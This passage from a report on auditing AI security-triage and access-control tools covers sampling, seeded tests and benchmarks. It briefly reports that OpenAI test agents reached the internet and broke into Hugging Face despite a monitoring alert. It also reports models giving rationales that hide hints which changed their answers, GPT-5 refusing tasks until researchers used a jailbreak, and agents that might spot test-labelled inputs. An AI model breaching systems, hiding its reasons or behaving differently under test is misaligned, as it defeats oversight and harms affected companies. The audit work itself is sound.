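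Across 41,832 runs, the worst model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of the cases where it had changed the model's answer, and the best did so in 89.9%. Young also cites earlier rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. These figures come from exam questions, so they don't predict how often a triage tool's rationale will be unfaithful. Because the rates vary so much between models, the test is worth repeating whenever a vendor changes the model.

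An auditor can adapt the design to alerts by adding a note to the ticket saying that a colleague considers the login harmless. If the note changes the verdict from escalation to closure, but the rationale mentions only the known device, the rationale has omitted a factor that changed the verdict.

There seems to be much less evidence on security classifiers. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) describes an earlier study in which ten SOC analysts assessed software-generated explanations. Analysts can judge whether an explanation is clear and useful, but they can't tell from reading it whether it is faithful. The one-fact test also works for classifiers, and is simpler because a classifier normally gives the same score for the same inputs.

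### How well analysts explain their own verdicts

Human analysts also have trouble explaining their verdicts. In April 2025, Moosmann and colleagues gave 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC six cases from alerts the SOC had received some weeks earlier. The analysts had 30 minutes for all six, with their usual tools and access rights but no AI. For each case, they decided whether the alarm was true or false and wrote down why.

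| Case | Correct verdicts, of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic allowed by a firewall rule | 11 | 1 |
| Blocked contact with an attacker's server | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi retransmission | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious script in quarantine | 10 | 4 |

The analysts got 60 of 72 verdicts right (83%). Moosmann and colleagues counted a correct explanation for 22 of those 60 (37%), or 39% of the 57 that came with any explanation. Their case-by-case results add up to 23 rather than 22, which barely changes the percentages.

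The 83% is less impressive than it looks because four of the six cases were false alarms. An analyst who called everything a false alarm would have scored 67%. The paper also labels the Windows connectivity check a false alarm in the main text but a true alarm in a footnote, so the right answer to 12 of the 72 decisions is in doubt.

Three reviewers judged the explanations. They generally accepted an explanation if it showed that the analyst understood the cause or would help a colleague, and they rejected remarks such as "everything is normal". They initially agreed in 82% of cases. Many analysts complained of missing information, but nearly all of it was in the logs or the asset database. Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations, and one analyst with more than ten years in IT gave some of the weakest.

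The experiment measured whether explanations were correct, not whether they were faithful to the analysts' reasoning. An analyst who writes "it looked normal" may be describing exactly how she decided, but the reviewers would reject her answer. The 37% therefore can't be compared directly with Young's acknowledgement rates. Analysts also had only about five minutes per case, so some may have understood the cause but explained it badly.

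The baseline is still sobering, though it comes from a small experiment in a single SOC. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents for similar work and found only one closely related study, with four practitioners. Auditors should be wary of judging a tool's rationales against analysts' closing notes, because a tool that learned to imitate the notes in this experiment would often give the wrong cause for the right verdict.

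### A triage tool described as auditable

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues present AIDR, a tool that gives three to five short reasons with each verdict, in *Information-Dense Reasoning for Efficient and Auditable Security Alert Triage* (December 2025). They use "auditable" to mean that an analyst can read these reasons and that the company keeps a log of decisions on its own systems. They reject tools that give only a verdict because these leave no audit trail.

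Zhao and colleagues train smaller models to write short reasons followed by a verdict. To create the training examples, a larger language model writes 10 to 15 reasoning steps for each alert. An algorithm then estimates how strongly each step affects the probability of the correct label and keeps the steps with the largest effect relative to their length.

The selection is sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons are faithful when the tool is in use. The algorithm measures each step's influence on the original model while building the training data, but nobody repeats the measurement on the trained model when it handles a new alert. The trained model has learned to write the kind of reasons that scored well in that measurement, and its verdict on the accountant's login could still depend on something else.

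Zhao and colleagues tested AIDR's accuracy, speed, missed threats, false alarms and cost. AIDR graded the risk correctly for 94.2% of alerts, compared with 90.1% for a version that wrote out longer reasoning. Without the short reasons, accuracy fell to 89.1%. This suggests that training on short reasons improves verdicts on average, but not that the reasons given for a particular alert produced its verdict. Zhao and colleagues also claim that short reasons improve analysts' confidence and reduce their mental effort, but they report no test with analysts.

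The paper gives the randomness setting as 0.7 in one paragraph and 0 in the next, so an auditor couldn't tell how much reruns should vary.

None of the experiments tested whether the reasons were faithful, although the data to do so were available. Zhao and colleagues could have taken alerts where AIDR cited a suspicious process, removed that process from the input, and counted how often the verdict changed.

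## Estimating how many attacks were closed as harmless

An auditor who reconstructs the accountant's case learns whether that closure was sound, but not how many others were wrong. To estimate that number, she can review a sample of closed alerts or run a seeded test, which plants known attacks and counts how many the software closes. She can also consult a benchmark, a published set of alerts whose creators know which ones belong to attacks.

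| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling closed alerts | Missed attacks among the company's own closures | It takes thousands of reviews, and reviewers make mistakes too |
| Seeded test | The miss rate for the kinds of attack planted | Other kinds of attack may fare worse |
| Benchmark | How different tools handle the same alerts | The alerts come from another network |

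### What a clean sample proves

Suppose the auditor draws 300 of the 9,000 alerts that the invented company's software closed yesterday, and an analyst finds no attack among them. If a share p of all closures belongs to attacks, one randomly drawn closure is harmless with probability 1 − p, and all n closures in a sample are harmless with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the value of p at which a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time:

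(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 300, the 95% upper bound p is just under 1%. If the true share of attacks were any higher, fewer than 5% of such samples would contain none. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same answer and is a quick way to check a vendor's claim in a meeting.

If 1% of the day's 9,000 closures were attack-related, the software would have missed 90 such alerts, more than the 50 the company actually gets in a day. Analysts confirmed 45 attack-related alerts among those the software escalated, so the auditor can only report that the miss rate is probably below 90 / (90 + 45), or 67%. The true rate is 5 / 50, or 10%. A sample of 300 closures would contain none of the day's five misses about 84% of the time.

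### How many closures to review

The auditor can also ask how large a sample must be to catch at least one miss. If she draws n of N closures, each missed attack has a chance of n / N of being in the sample. The chance that all m missed attacks stay out of it is roughly (1 − n/N)^m. Setting this to 5% gives:

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

| Period | Closures (N) | Missed attack alerts (m) | Sample needed (n) |
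|---|---|---|---|
| One day | 9,000 | 5 | about 4,060 |
| 30 days | 270,000 | 150 | about 5,340 |
| One year | 3,285,000 | 1,825 | about 5,390 |

For a single day, she would have to review almost half the closures. Over 30 days she needs to review only 178 a day, and extending the period to a year adds almost nothing to the total. For long periods, the sample size depends mainly on how rare the misses are. Here one closure in 1,800 is a miss, so she needs to review about 3 × 1,800 = 5,400 closures in total.

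Pooling produces an average, which can easily hide one terrible week. If the vendor replaced the model on the 15th, a 30-day sample also mixes results from two models.

The auditor doesn't know m, so she calculates it from the miss rate the company has said it will accept. If 1,350 attack alerts were caught in 30 days, a 10% limit allows 150 missed ones, and a sample of 5,340 closed alerts with no attacks in it would support the claim that the company is within its limit. A 5% limit allows only 71, and the attack-free sample would need about 11,200 alerts.

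Catching one miss is also much easier than estimating how many there are. A sample of 5,340 would contain about three of the 150 misses on average. If the auditor finds exactly three, her best estimate is 3 / 5,340 × 270,000, or about 152. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 31 to 443, which corresponds to a miss rate between 2% and 25%.

At five minutes per alert, 5,340 reviews would take 445 hours, or about 11 weeks for one analyst. Elastic, which sells SIEM software, says a manual investigation in its own SOC takes 30 minutes. At that pace, the sample would take 2,670 hours, well over a year of one person's work.

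### Stratified samples

The auditor can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews by dividing the closures into groups, called strata, and choosing how many to sample from each. At Elastic's SOC, fixed queries close the plain false alarms and AI agents investigate the rest, so the auditor can treat the closures from each as a stratum. The auditor can also divide closures by a classifier's scores, since alerts scored just below the threshold are probably riskier than those far below it.

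Suppose the invented company's 30 days of closures fall into three strata, and the auditor reviews 1,000 from each.

| Stratum | Closures | Actual misses | Reviewed | Misses found | Weight | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed by a fixed rule | 180,000 | 15 | 1,000 | 0 | 180 | 0 |
| Closed by the model, low score | 81,000 | 45 | 1,000 | 1 | 81 | 81 |
| Closed by the model, near the threshold | 9,000 | 90 | 1,000 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
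| Total | 270,000 | 150 | 3,000 | 11 | | 171 |

The weight is the number of closures that each reviewed closure stands for, 9,000 / 1,000 = 9 in the stratum near the threshold. The estimate is the sum over the strata:

estimated misses = sum of (closures in stratum / closures reviewed) × misses found

Leaving out the weights causes a large error. The auditor found 11 misses in 3,000 reviews, or 0.37%. Applying that rate to all 270,000 closures gives 990 misses, more than six times the true number, because she deliberately sampled more heavily where misses were common.

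With this design she is almost certain to find at least one miss, whereas a simple random sample of 3,000 would find one only 81% of the time. The estimate of the total improves much less. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, falls from about 116 misses to about 84. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the two large strata, where finding or overlooking a single miss changes the estimate by 81 or 180.

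The zero in the first row is also weak evidence that the stratum has few misses. A sample of 1,000 with no misses only bounds their share at about 0.3%, or 540 of the stratum's 180,000 alerts. If a bad fixed rule had closed all 150 missed attacks, the stratified sample would have only a 57% chance of including at least one, which is lower than the simple random sample's chance. An auditor who samples less from strata that seem low-risk is assuming she already knows where the errors are.

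### Who decides that a closure was wrong

All these calculations hold only if the reviewer recognises every attack she reviews. In the experiment by Moosmann and colleagues, analysts with about five minutes per case got 83% of their verdicts right. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the missed attacks, the 30-day sample has to grow from 5,340 to about 6,670.

Mistakes in the other direction can do more damage. If reviewers wrongly call 1% of harmless closures attacks, a sample of 5,340 yields about 53 false misses alongside 3 real ones. Someone has to investigate every apparent miss thoroughly before the auditor counts it. Reviewers should also give their verdicts before seeing the software's, which can influence them.

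Vendors often report agreement with analysts instead of a miss rate. Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour* (2026) gives results from customer trials that Stellar Cyber, which sells SOC software, ran over 124 days. The software evaluated 138,475 alerts, closed 8,047 as false positives, escalated 1,875 as real threats and agreed with human analysts 99.7% of the time.

The 8,047 closures are 64% of the verdicts issued, which implies about 12,600 verdicts. But the announcement, as carried in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time* (2026), applies the 64% to all 138,475 alerts, which would mean almost 89,000 closures.

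The miss rate depends on whether the 0.3% disagreement rate applies to 12,600 verdicts or 138,475 alerts. Suppose every disagreement was an attack closed as harmless and every escalated alert was a real attack. Then 0.3% of 12,600 verdicts is 38 missed attack alerts, a miss rate of 2%, while 0.3% of 138,475 alerts is 415, a miss rate of 18%. As with AACT, mistakes that the software and the analysts share count as agreement, so the true miss rate could be higher than either figure.

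### Seeded tests

In a seeded test the auditor knows the right answer because she created the attack. Suppose she uses test accounts to stage 60 impossible-travel logins from unfamiliar laptops, and the triage software escalates all 60. The formula for a clean sample applies again, with p now standing for the miss rate itself:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

If the software catches all 60 planted attacks, the upper bound on its miss rate is therefore near 5%, compared with 67% from the 300 sampled closures. The planted logins give a tighter bound because all of them are attacks, while almost every sampled closure is harmless and reveals little about how the software treats attacks. If the software misses one of the 60, the upper bound rises to about 8%. To get the bound down to 1%, the auditor would have to plant 299 attacks and the software would have to catch them all.

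The 5% applies only to logins like the ones she planted. It doesn't cover a thief who uses the accountant's own laptop, or malware on a payroll server. She could plant ten seeds for each of six kinds of attack instead, but even if the system caught all ten of one kind, its miss rate for that kind could be as high as 26%. Nobody can guarantee that real attacks come in the same mix as the seeds, but if they did, the overall 5% would still hold.

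The seeds also have to differ from one another, because sending a classifier the same login 60 times in effect tests one case. She should vary the cities, times, accounts and devices, and avoid names such as "audit-test-01", which an LLM agent could read and take into account.

Auditors need to trace each seed through the whole process. If only 48 of the 60 logins set off an alert, the test of the triage software has 48 cases, and the bound is 6%. The other 12 expose a gap in detection that sampling closed alerts could not have revealed. Such gaps are common. *Anatomy of an Attack*, by Unit 42, the incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that in 75% of the incidents the team analysed, the logs held clear evidence of the attack that nobody had noticed.

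Afterwards, someone has to remove the seeds from the software's training data. Any left in could make a classifier like AACT more likely to flag the addresses the auditor borrowed, which would make her next test look better than it should.

Vendors have started to recommend both methods. *AI-led security centres warned over missed threats* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a paper in which the vendor Secure.com advises companies to review automatically closed low-severity alerts and to stage attacks to see whether their tools detect them. Secure.com also claims that AI detection tools lose 45 to 50% of their tested accuracy in live use. Lagonsin doesn't name the tests behind that figure, so an auditor shouldn't use it to correct a vendor's numbers. Still, it is plausible that accuracy falls in live use, and this is the main reason for caution about benchmarks.

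### ALERT-BENCH

ALERT-BENCH (Tsegai and colleagues, October 2026) tests LLM agents that triage alerts by searching a replay of four days of recorded activity. The recording contains a staged attack, so the researchers know which alerts belong to it. They drew 1,247 alerts, 225 of them attack-related, and ran five methods on each, all with OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

| Method | How the agent investigates | Attack alerts missed, of 225 | Miss rate |
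|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes a few searches and gives a verdict in one pass | 91 | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 | 51.1% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search after seeing the last result | 116 | 51.6% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three investigations and takes the majority verdict | 122 | 54.2% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Writes and answers checking questions, then revises its verdict | 158 | 70.2% |

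The counts for Self-Refine and ReAct can be calculated from other figures in the paper. The simplest method did best, and the one that used the most computing did worst. Chain-of-Verification caught 121 attack alerts before its checking stage and only 67 after it.

A SOC manager who chose a tool by analyst workload alone would have picked one of the worst of the five tools. Self-Consistency sent the smallest share of alerts to analysts, 8.5%, but it missed more than half of the attack-related alerts.

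The agents' tendency to dismiss alerts after empty searches probably explains part of the failure. Of the 602 misses across all five methods, 211 (35%) came from investigations that had not retrieved a single record. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Some of these alerts may have been harder, so the figures don't prove that the empty results caused the misses. But ReAct and Direct-Prompt escalated similar numbers (79 and 85) of the 120 attack alerts for which both retrieved records, so much of the difference between them seems to come from how often they retrieved none.

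Closing an alert after an empty search also looks like a good habit, since it was right in 937 of 1,148 cases (82%) and would almost always be right in a real SOC, where attacks are far rarer. An auditor who has the search logs can put these closures in their own stratum and sample it heavily.

The agents also did no more investigation before closing an alert than before escalating one, although nobody may look at a closed alert again. All five methods made about as many searches in both cases, and four retrieved fewer records before closing an alert.

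The methods often missed different attacks. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 (88%) were escalated by at least one of the five methods and 26 by none. A company could therefore run a second tool on the alerts it closed and give the auditor, as another stratum, those that the second tool would escalate. The auditor would still need a random sample, because attacks that both tools miss, like those 26, would not appear in that stratum.

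### What a lookup table would score

The 40.4% is less informative than it seems, because the rule that raised each alert almost gives away the answer.

| Detection rule | Attack-related | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error in the 400 range | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated 400 errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Start of an encrypted connection | 3 | 273 |
| Successful mail login | 0 | 433 |
| Generic intrusion alert | 0 | 275 |
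| Virus database update | 0 | 25 |
| 14 other rules | 2 | 16 |
| Total | 225 | 1,022 |

The two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from these two rules and closed the rest would catch 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, and it wouldn't need to search anything. Its miss rate of 2.2% is lower than that of all five methods. AIDA, the agent design that Tsegai and colleagues built to fix the problems they found, missed 3.1%.

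The comparison is a little unfair to the agents, because whoever writes such a lookup has already seen the answers, while the agents had no training on this network. The lookup also wouldn't work in a real company, where broken links and faulty browsers cause 400 errors all day. The benchmark is still a reasonable way to compare methods that all start with the same information.

But the miss rates mostly measure how agents handle scans. The 220 alerts came from an attacker scanning a web server for hidden directories and for weaknesses in WordPress, a program for running websites. A single failed web request looks harmless, so an agent has to find the hundreds around it to recognise a scan. Direct-Prompt caught 86 of the 126 alerts about directories and 47 of the 94 about WordPress. Many SOCs would consider a missed scan less serious than a missed break-in. The sample contains only two alerts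 in which the attacker gained higher privileges on a machine, far too few to estimate a miss rate for such attacks.

The 225 alerts are also not fully independent, because they all come from the same staged attack. They resemble 60 seeds with only small differences between them. Tsegai and colleagues tested the five methods only on this recording, which they chose partly because it had the fewest alerts of the eight available, making repeated runs affordable. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so a tool built on a 2026 model could do much better.

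When a vendor cites a benchmark, the auditor can ask for the same breakdown by detection rule and calculate what a lookup by rule would score. If the lookup scores as well as the product, the benchmark does not show that the product can investigate.

### SIABench and smaller tests

Results look much better on SIABench, the benchmark in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*. Its triage part has 135 alerts, 55 of them attack-related. The researchers took two public collections of network traffic, cut the recordings into pieces of about 10,000 packets, and ran two common intrusion-detection programs over them. They matched the resulting alerts with the labels in the collections. For each alert, the agent received the traffic recording and had to classify the alert as a true or false positive.

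| Model | Missed, first collection (50 attack alerts) | Missed, second collection (5) | Harmless alerts called attacks, of 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 1 | 34 |

Claude's overall miss rate is 1 in 55, or 1.8%, and GPT-5's is 5.5%. SIABench gives the agent the right evidence, so the agent can't search in the wrong place, and its attacks differ from those in ALERT-BENCH. No experiment has separated the effects of these differences from the effect of a better model, so the results don't show that newer models have solved the problem ALERT-BENCH exposed. Both collections have been public for years, so the models may also have seen descriptions of them in training.

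The samples are also small. One miss in 55 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 8%. In the second collection, every model missed one of five attack alerts (20%), but the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from below 1% to above 70%.

Claude classified 7 of 80 harmless alerts as attacks, a false alarm rate of 8.75%. At the invented company, which has a realistic base rate and 9,950 harmless alerts a day, the same false alarm rate would send about 870 of them to analysts daily.

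In the experiment, GPT-5 triggered policy-violation errors on some of the benchmark's security tasks, and the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's restrictions, to get it to finish them. A company's triage tool may run into the same refusals on alerts that contain attack code. The auditor should find out whether the tool escalates those alerts, leaves them open or closes them.

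The smallest tests provide almost no evidence about miss rates. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared an LLM agent with fixed rules on six invented alerts. The agent made no mistakes, while the rules caught 75% of the attacks, so they must have missed one of four. The survey concludes that LLM-based triage can reduce missed detections, but catching all four attacks still leaves an upper bound of 53% on the agent's miss rate.

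### Breaches after a closed alert

A search of news and incident reports found no named breach in which triage software had closed the relevant alert. This is weak evidence that such breaches are rare, because the search was brief, companies seldom publish their alert histories, and incident reports may not mention whether a person or a program closed an alert.

The closest cases involve people. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the 3CX breach to argue that AI agents need stronger evidence before they close alerts. In that 2023 attack, intruders hid malicious code in an update of 3CX's business phone program. Security software flagged the program, but some customers at first took the warnings for false alarms. A triage model trained on those customers' verdicts would have learned to close the same alerts.

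In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an internal team noticed in late May that the agents were reaching the open internet, and that a monitoring alert on 27 June didn't stop the evaluation. Neither article says that software closed that alert, but an escalated alert can also fail if nobody acts on it.

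The best evidence that security software wrongly marks attacks as dealt with comes from a vendor, Intezer, and names no victims. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Intezer scanned the memory of machines behind 82,000 alerts and found active infections in 2,600 cases. The security software on the machines had already marked 51% of those cases, about 1,330, as "mitigated". This is consistent with the figure of over 1.6% of scans in Intezer's *Alert fatigue is costing you*. A triage tool that closes every alert marked "mitigated" would have closed all 1,330. The share may be lower elsewhere, but auditors can easily check a tool's settings for this rule. Alerts closed under it make another good stratum.

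The auditor can also start from the attacks that the company confirmed in the past year. For each one, she can search the log for earlier alerts about the same accounts, machines and addresses, and note who or what closed them. If software had closed such an alert in 4 of 20 incidents, she would have four documented misses after a few days' work. She can't calculate a miss rate from them, because attacks that nobody has discovered aren't on the list. Some companies hire outside specialists to search for those. Kaspersky's *Missed incidents, persistent threats, and response gaps* describes such searches from 2025, which combined scans of machines with a review of logs and network traffic. Its cases include intrusions that had gone unnoticed for years.

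## Checking access decisions for wrong grants and wrong refusals

Whether an access decision is right depends on the standard the auditor compares it with, whereas an alert either belonged to an attack or didn't, even if nobody finds out. The company's written policy, its past approvals and the needs of the job can conflict, so she has to choose a standard before counting errors. She then tests grants and refusals separately, looks for access that gives one person conflicting duties, and compares the access people received with what they later used.

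### Policy, past approvals and need

Suppose the invented company's policy lets only employees on the payroll team export bank details, but for years managers have also approved exports by the team's contractors. Three people now request permission to export the details.

| Requester | Written policy | Past approvals | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant, who enters overtime | Grant | Grant | Refuse |
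| A contractor on the payroll team, who prepares salary payments | Refuse | Grant | Grant |
| An IT engineer, who has to repair the export | Refuse | Refuse | Grant |

An auditor should normally start from the written policy, because the company has committed to it and she can cite it in her report. If the policy also requires least privilege, the accountant's grant breaks it. If it doesn't, the auditor can report that the policy is too loose, but she can't blame the software for applying it. The engineer's case also points to a fault in the policy, because following it would block a necessary repair.

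Past approvals are the most convenient reference because a company may have thousands of them, but they are also the least reliable. Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* (2025) describes a study in which people decided what personal data a simulated assistant could use. About 90% shared data that the task didn't need in at least some scenarios. Participants also withheld Social Security numbers almost half the time, even for tasks that required them. They were consumers, not managers, but past approvals at work may well contain both kinds of error.

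To find out whether a permission is needed, the auditor has to ask someone who knows the work, preferably not the manager who approved the request. A good question is which task would fail without the permission.

### Testing grants and refusals separately

Each kind of error needs its own rate:

wrong-grant rate = wrong grants / requests the company should refuse

wrong-refusal rate = wrong refusals / requests the company should grant

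A single accuracy figure can hide a large difference between the rates of wrong grants and wrong refusals. Almheiri, Kongrat and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations*, trained models to decide whether a person in a given role may ask a company's AI assistant a particular question. On one of their constructed datasets, the most accurate classifier got 90.0% of decisions right. It refused 4.7% of proper requests but granted 18.9% of improper ones.

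Suppose software with the same two rates handles 1,000 requests a month at the invented company, 900 of them proper.

| | Granted | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper requests | 858 | 42 | 900 |
| Improper requests | 19 | 81 | 100 |
| Total | 877 | 123 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises to 93.9% only because the mix of requests has changed, not because the software has improved. Almheiri and colleagues describe their test set as half proper and half improper requests, but their published rates are consistent with 90.0% accuracy only if about 63% of the requests were proper.

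The table also shows that an auditor will find errors faster among refusals than among grants. About a third of the refusals are wrong (42 of 123), so a sample of 30 should contain around ten mistakes. Only 2% of the grants are wrong (19 of 877), so a sample of 30 would contain no mistakes about half the time. The sampling formulas for closed alerts also apply to grants.

Seeded requests help catch the rare errors. The auditor can submit improper requests from test accounts and withdraw any access the software grants. The test set in the paper suggests three kinds: requests from a role without the necessary rights, a role that doesn't exist in the company, and a role with a mistyped name. She also needs proper requests, because software that refused everything would pass a test made up only of improper ones.

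### Conflicting duties

Two grants can each be right and still add up to a forbidden combination. Suppose the accountant still has permission from her old job to register suppliers, and now receives permission to approve payments. She could invent a supplier and pay it. Nobi and colleagues note that role-based access control can prevent such combinations by making two roles mutually exclusive. This doesn't help if she holds one of the permissions outside any role, or in a second system whose permissions aren't recorded in the first.

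The auditor therefore needs a list of forbidden pairs and a list of everything each person can do in any system, including through program accounts they manage. With 2,000 employees and 40 forbidden pairs, a script can check all 80,000 combinations in seconds, so the auditor has no reason to sample.

The software's own check can fail because of timing. If a test account requests both permissions at once, and the software compares each request only with the permissions the account already holds, it may grant both.

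### What unused access proves

Suppose 18 people on the payroll team can export bank details. According to the log for the past 90 days, three did so every week, one did so once, and 14 never did. The 14 are good candidates for losing this access, but the log doesn't prove that it was wrong to grant it. Some of them needed it for a data migration two years ago and should have lost it afterwards.

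People who have no logged use of their access may still need it. A deputy may prepare payments only when a colleague is ill, and someone else may run a report every January. Emergency access ideally goes unused for years. Before recommending removal, the auditor should compare the period the log covers with how often the job is done, and ask the system's owner. She should also check that the log records use of the permission itself, not just sign-ins.

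Use doesn't prove need either. The person who exported the details once may have been curious, or an attacker may have had her password.

When the system refuses a request, the auditor can't examine how the access was later used. The auditor can instead look for refusals that a person overturned within a few weeks, and for colleagues who started sharing a login after one of them was refused.

### Deny rules copied from the policy text

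Companies often put fixed deny rules behind a learned model to stop its worst mistakes, and these rules can themselves cause a large number of wrong refusals. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026), in *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, a preprint from October, examined a design with three parts:

- **Mined rules**, which software extracts from access logs, answer the requests on which all matching rules agree.
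- **A learned model** answers the rest, where no rule matches or the matching rules contradict each other.
- **Deny rules** come last and override the other two parts.

Engineers can prove that the last step always runs, and they can measure the model's errors, but neither check shows whether the list of deny rules is correct. A person normally writes that list after reading the company's policy.

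The audit covered all five policies in ABAC Lab, a public collection for research on attribute-based access control. Each policy has a description in ordinary English and a set of formal rules. One of the researchers wrote deny rules from the English text. Three Claude models did the same without seeing the formal rules or any results. A program then checked every deny rule against every possible request, up to 794,250 for a single policy, and counted a deny rule as wrong if it blocked any request that the formal rules grant.

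The table covers deny rules copied from explicit restrictions, which are sentences with words such as "only" or "except". Only two of the five policies contain such restrictions. The last two columns show how much of the access granted by each policy would have been withheld if the writer's full list had been used unchecked.

| Writer | Wrong deny rules | Grants withheld, E-Document policy | Grants withheld, Workforce policy |
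|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 16 of 23 | 51.6% | 54.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 of 36 | 15.9% | 54.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22 of 38 | 26.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 23 of 35 | 70.2% | 78.0% |

Together, the three models got 63 of 109 wrong (58%), compared with 70% for the researcher.

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati sensibly kept a separate count of deny rules that came from misreading a policy. For example, one healthcare rule lets the author of an item read it but restricts nobody, so a deny rule that blocks everyone else is a misreading. Of the researcher's 25 deny rules without an explicit restriction behind them, 13 were wrong. Adding these to the 16 would have attributed the researcher's errors to the policies.

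These rates come from two policies, one person who had also seen the results, and three models from the same company, so they don't show how often companies' deny rules are wrong. The individual errors are more reliable evidence because anyone can rerun the check and see which permitted requests a rule blocks. For 15 restriction sentences, every deny rule written was wrong.

### A local "only", checked exhaustively

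Most of the wrong deny rules came from applying an "only" in one section of a policy to the whole policy. An "only" usually applies just to its own section, and a rule elsewhere grants an exception. In 97% of the cases where a deny rule blocked a permitted request, the permission came from a different rule than the sentence the writer had copied.

Suppose the invented company's policy has these two sentences:

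- Section 2, payroll: "Only payroll staff may view or export bank details."
- Section 7, audits: "Internal auditors may view bank details."

Someone reads section 2 and writes a deny rule that stops everyone outside payroll from viewing or exporting bank details. With three departments and two actions, there are six possible requests.

| Request | Policy as a whole | Deny rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
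| Payroll, view | Grants | Doesn't apply | Correct |
| Payroll, export | Grants | Doesn't apply | Correct |
| Internal audit, view | Grants, under section 7 | Refuses | Wrong refusal |
| Internal audit, export | Refuses | Refuses | Correct |
| Sales, view | Refuses | Refuses | Correct |
| Sales, export | Refuses | Refuses | Correct |

The deny rule fails because it blocks one request that the policy grants. A narrower version blocks exports by anyone outside payroll, and views by anyone outside both payroll and internal audit. This version passes because the policy grants none of the three requests it blocks.

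E-Document contains almost the same conflict. One rule lets only the sales department view invoices, and another lets auditors at the same bank read them. All four writers got this conflict wrong. Limiting deny rules to the organisation their section is about fixed only 11 of the 79 wrong rules, because the exception was often elsewhere in the same organisation's part of the policy.

The check doesn't show which sentence the company meant. It treats the formal rules as correct, so it always marks the deny rule as the error. If the company wanted to keep auditors away from bank details, the error is in section 7. The auditor should take each conflict to the policy's owner before anyone changes a rule.

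A deny rule can also pass because it does nothing. If it stops exports by "temps" but the staff directory calls them "contractors", it covers no requests, so it blocks no permitted ones. Twelve of the models' 113 deny rules were empty in this way. For each rule, the auditor should therefore ask how many possible requests it covers, which must be above zero, and how many of those the policy grants, which must be zero.

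Sampling is a poor substitute for checking every request. A deny rule that wrongly blocks 400 of 600,000 possible requests has a 51% chance of passing a random test of 1,000. The full check is also fast. On a laptop from 2014, listing all 600,000 E-Document requests took less than half a second, and checking 55 deny rules across the five policies took about a tenth of a second. If a policy depends on amounts or times of day, there may be too many possible requests to list. Tools such as Amazon's Zelkova, which analyses access policies in its cloud, can then use logical reasoning to search for a request that breaks the rule.

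### How one error rate can reverse a verdict

Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati also measured a learned model with and without the researcher's deny rules. The checked list contains only rules that passed. Because 15% of the training examples were deliberately mislabelled, the model's own error rates are weak evidence about real products, but the comparison between the lists is still useful.

| Design | Wrong grants, E-Document | Wrong refusals, E-Document | Wrong grants, Workforce | Wrong refusals, Workforce |
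|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 30.3% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| Model and checked deny rules | 28.4% | 5.8% | 16.4% | 3.1% |
| Model and unchecked deny rules | 8.0% | 53.8% | 15.8% | 58.0% |

A vendor who reported only wrong grants would recommend the unchecked list for both policies. With E-Document's rates and the invented company's 900 proper and 100 improper requests a month, the unchecked list would prevent about 20 wrong grants but add about 430 wrong refusals. Few companies would accept that trade-off, and those that might should still see both numbers.

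The same problem affects the choice between mined rules and the model. If a company lets the rules answer some requests in the model's place, the effect on either error rate is:

change in error rate = share of requests the rules answer × (rules' error rate − model's error rate)

All three terms refer only to requests the policy grants in the case of wrong refusals, and only to requests it refuses in the case of wrong grants. The table compares three sets of mined rules with the model on the E-Document requests that each set answers.

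| Mined rules kept | Wrong refusals, rules | Wrong refusals, model | Wrong grants, rules | Wrong grants, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 100% | 5.8% | 0% | 30.3% |
| Grants only | 0% | 4.8% | 100% | 71.5% |
| A balance of both | 1.1% | 4.4% | 12.5% | 24.0% |

If a report counts only wrong grants, rules that refuse every request will beat the model because they never grant access. Rules that grant every request have the same advantage if the report counts only wrong refusals. A company can easily end up with rules that refuse everything by accident. Policies refuse most possible requests, so if software keeps the mined rules that match the most requests, it may keep only refusal rules.

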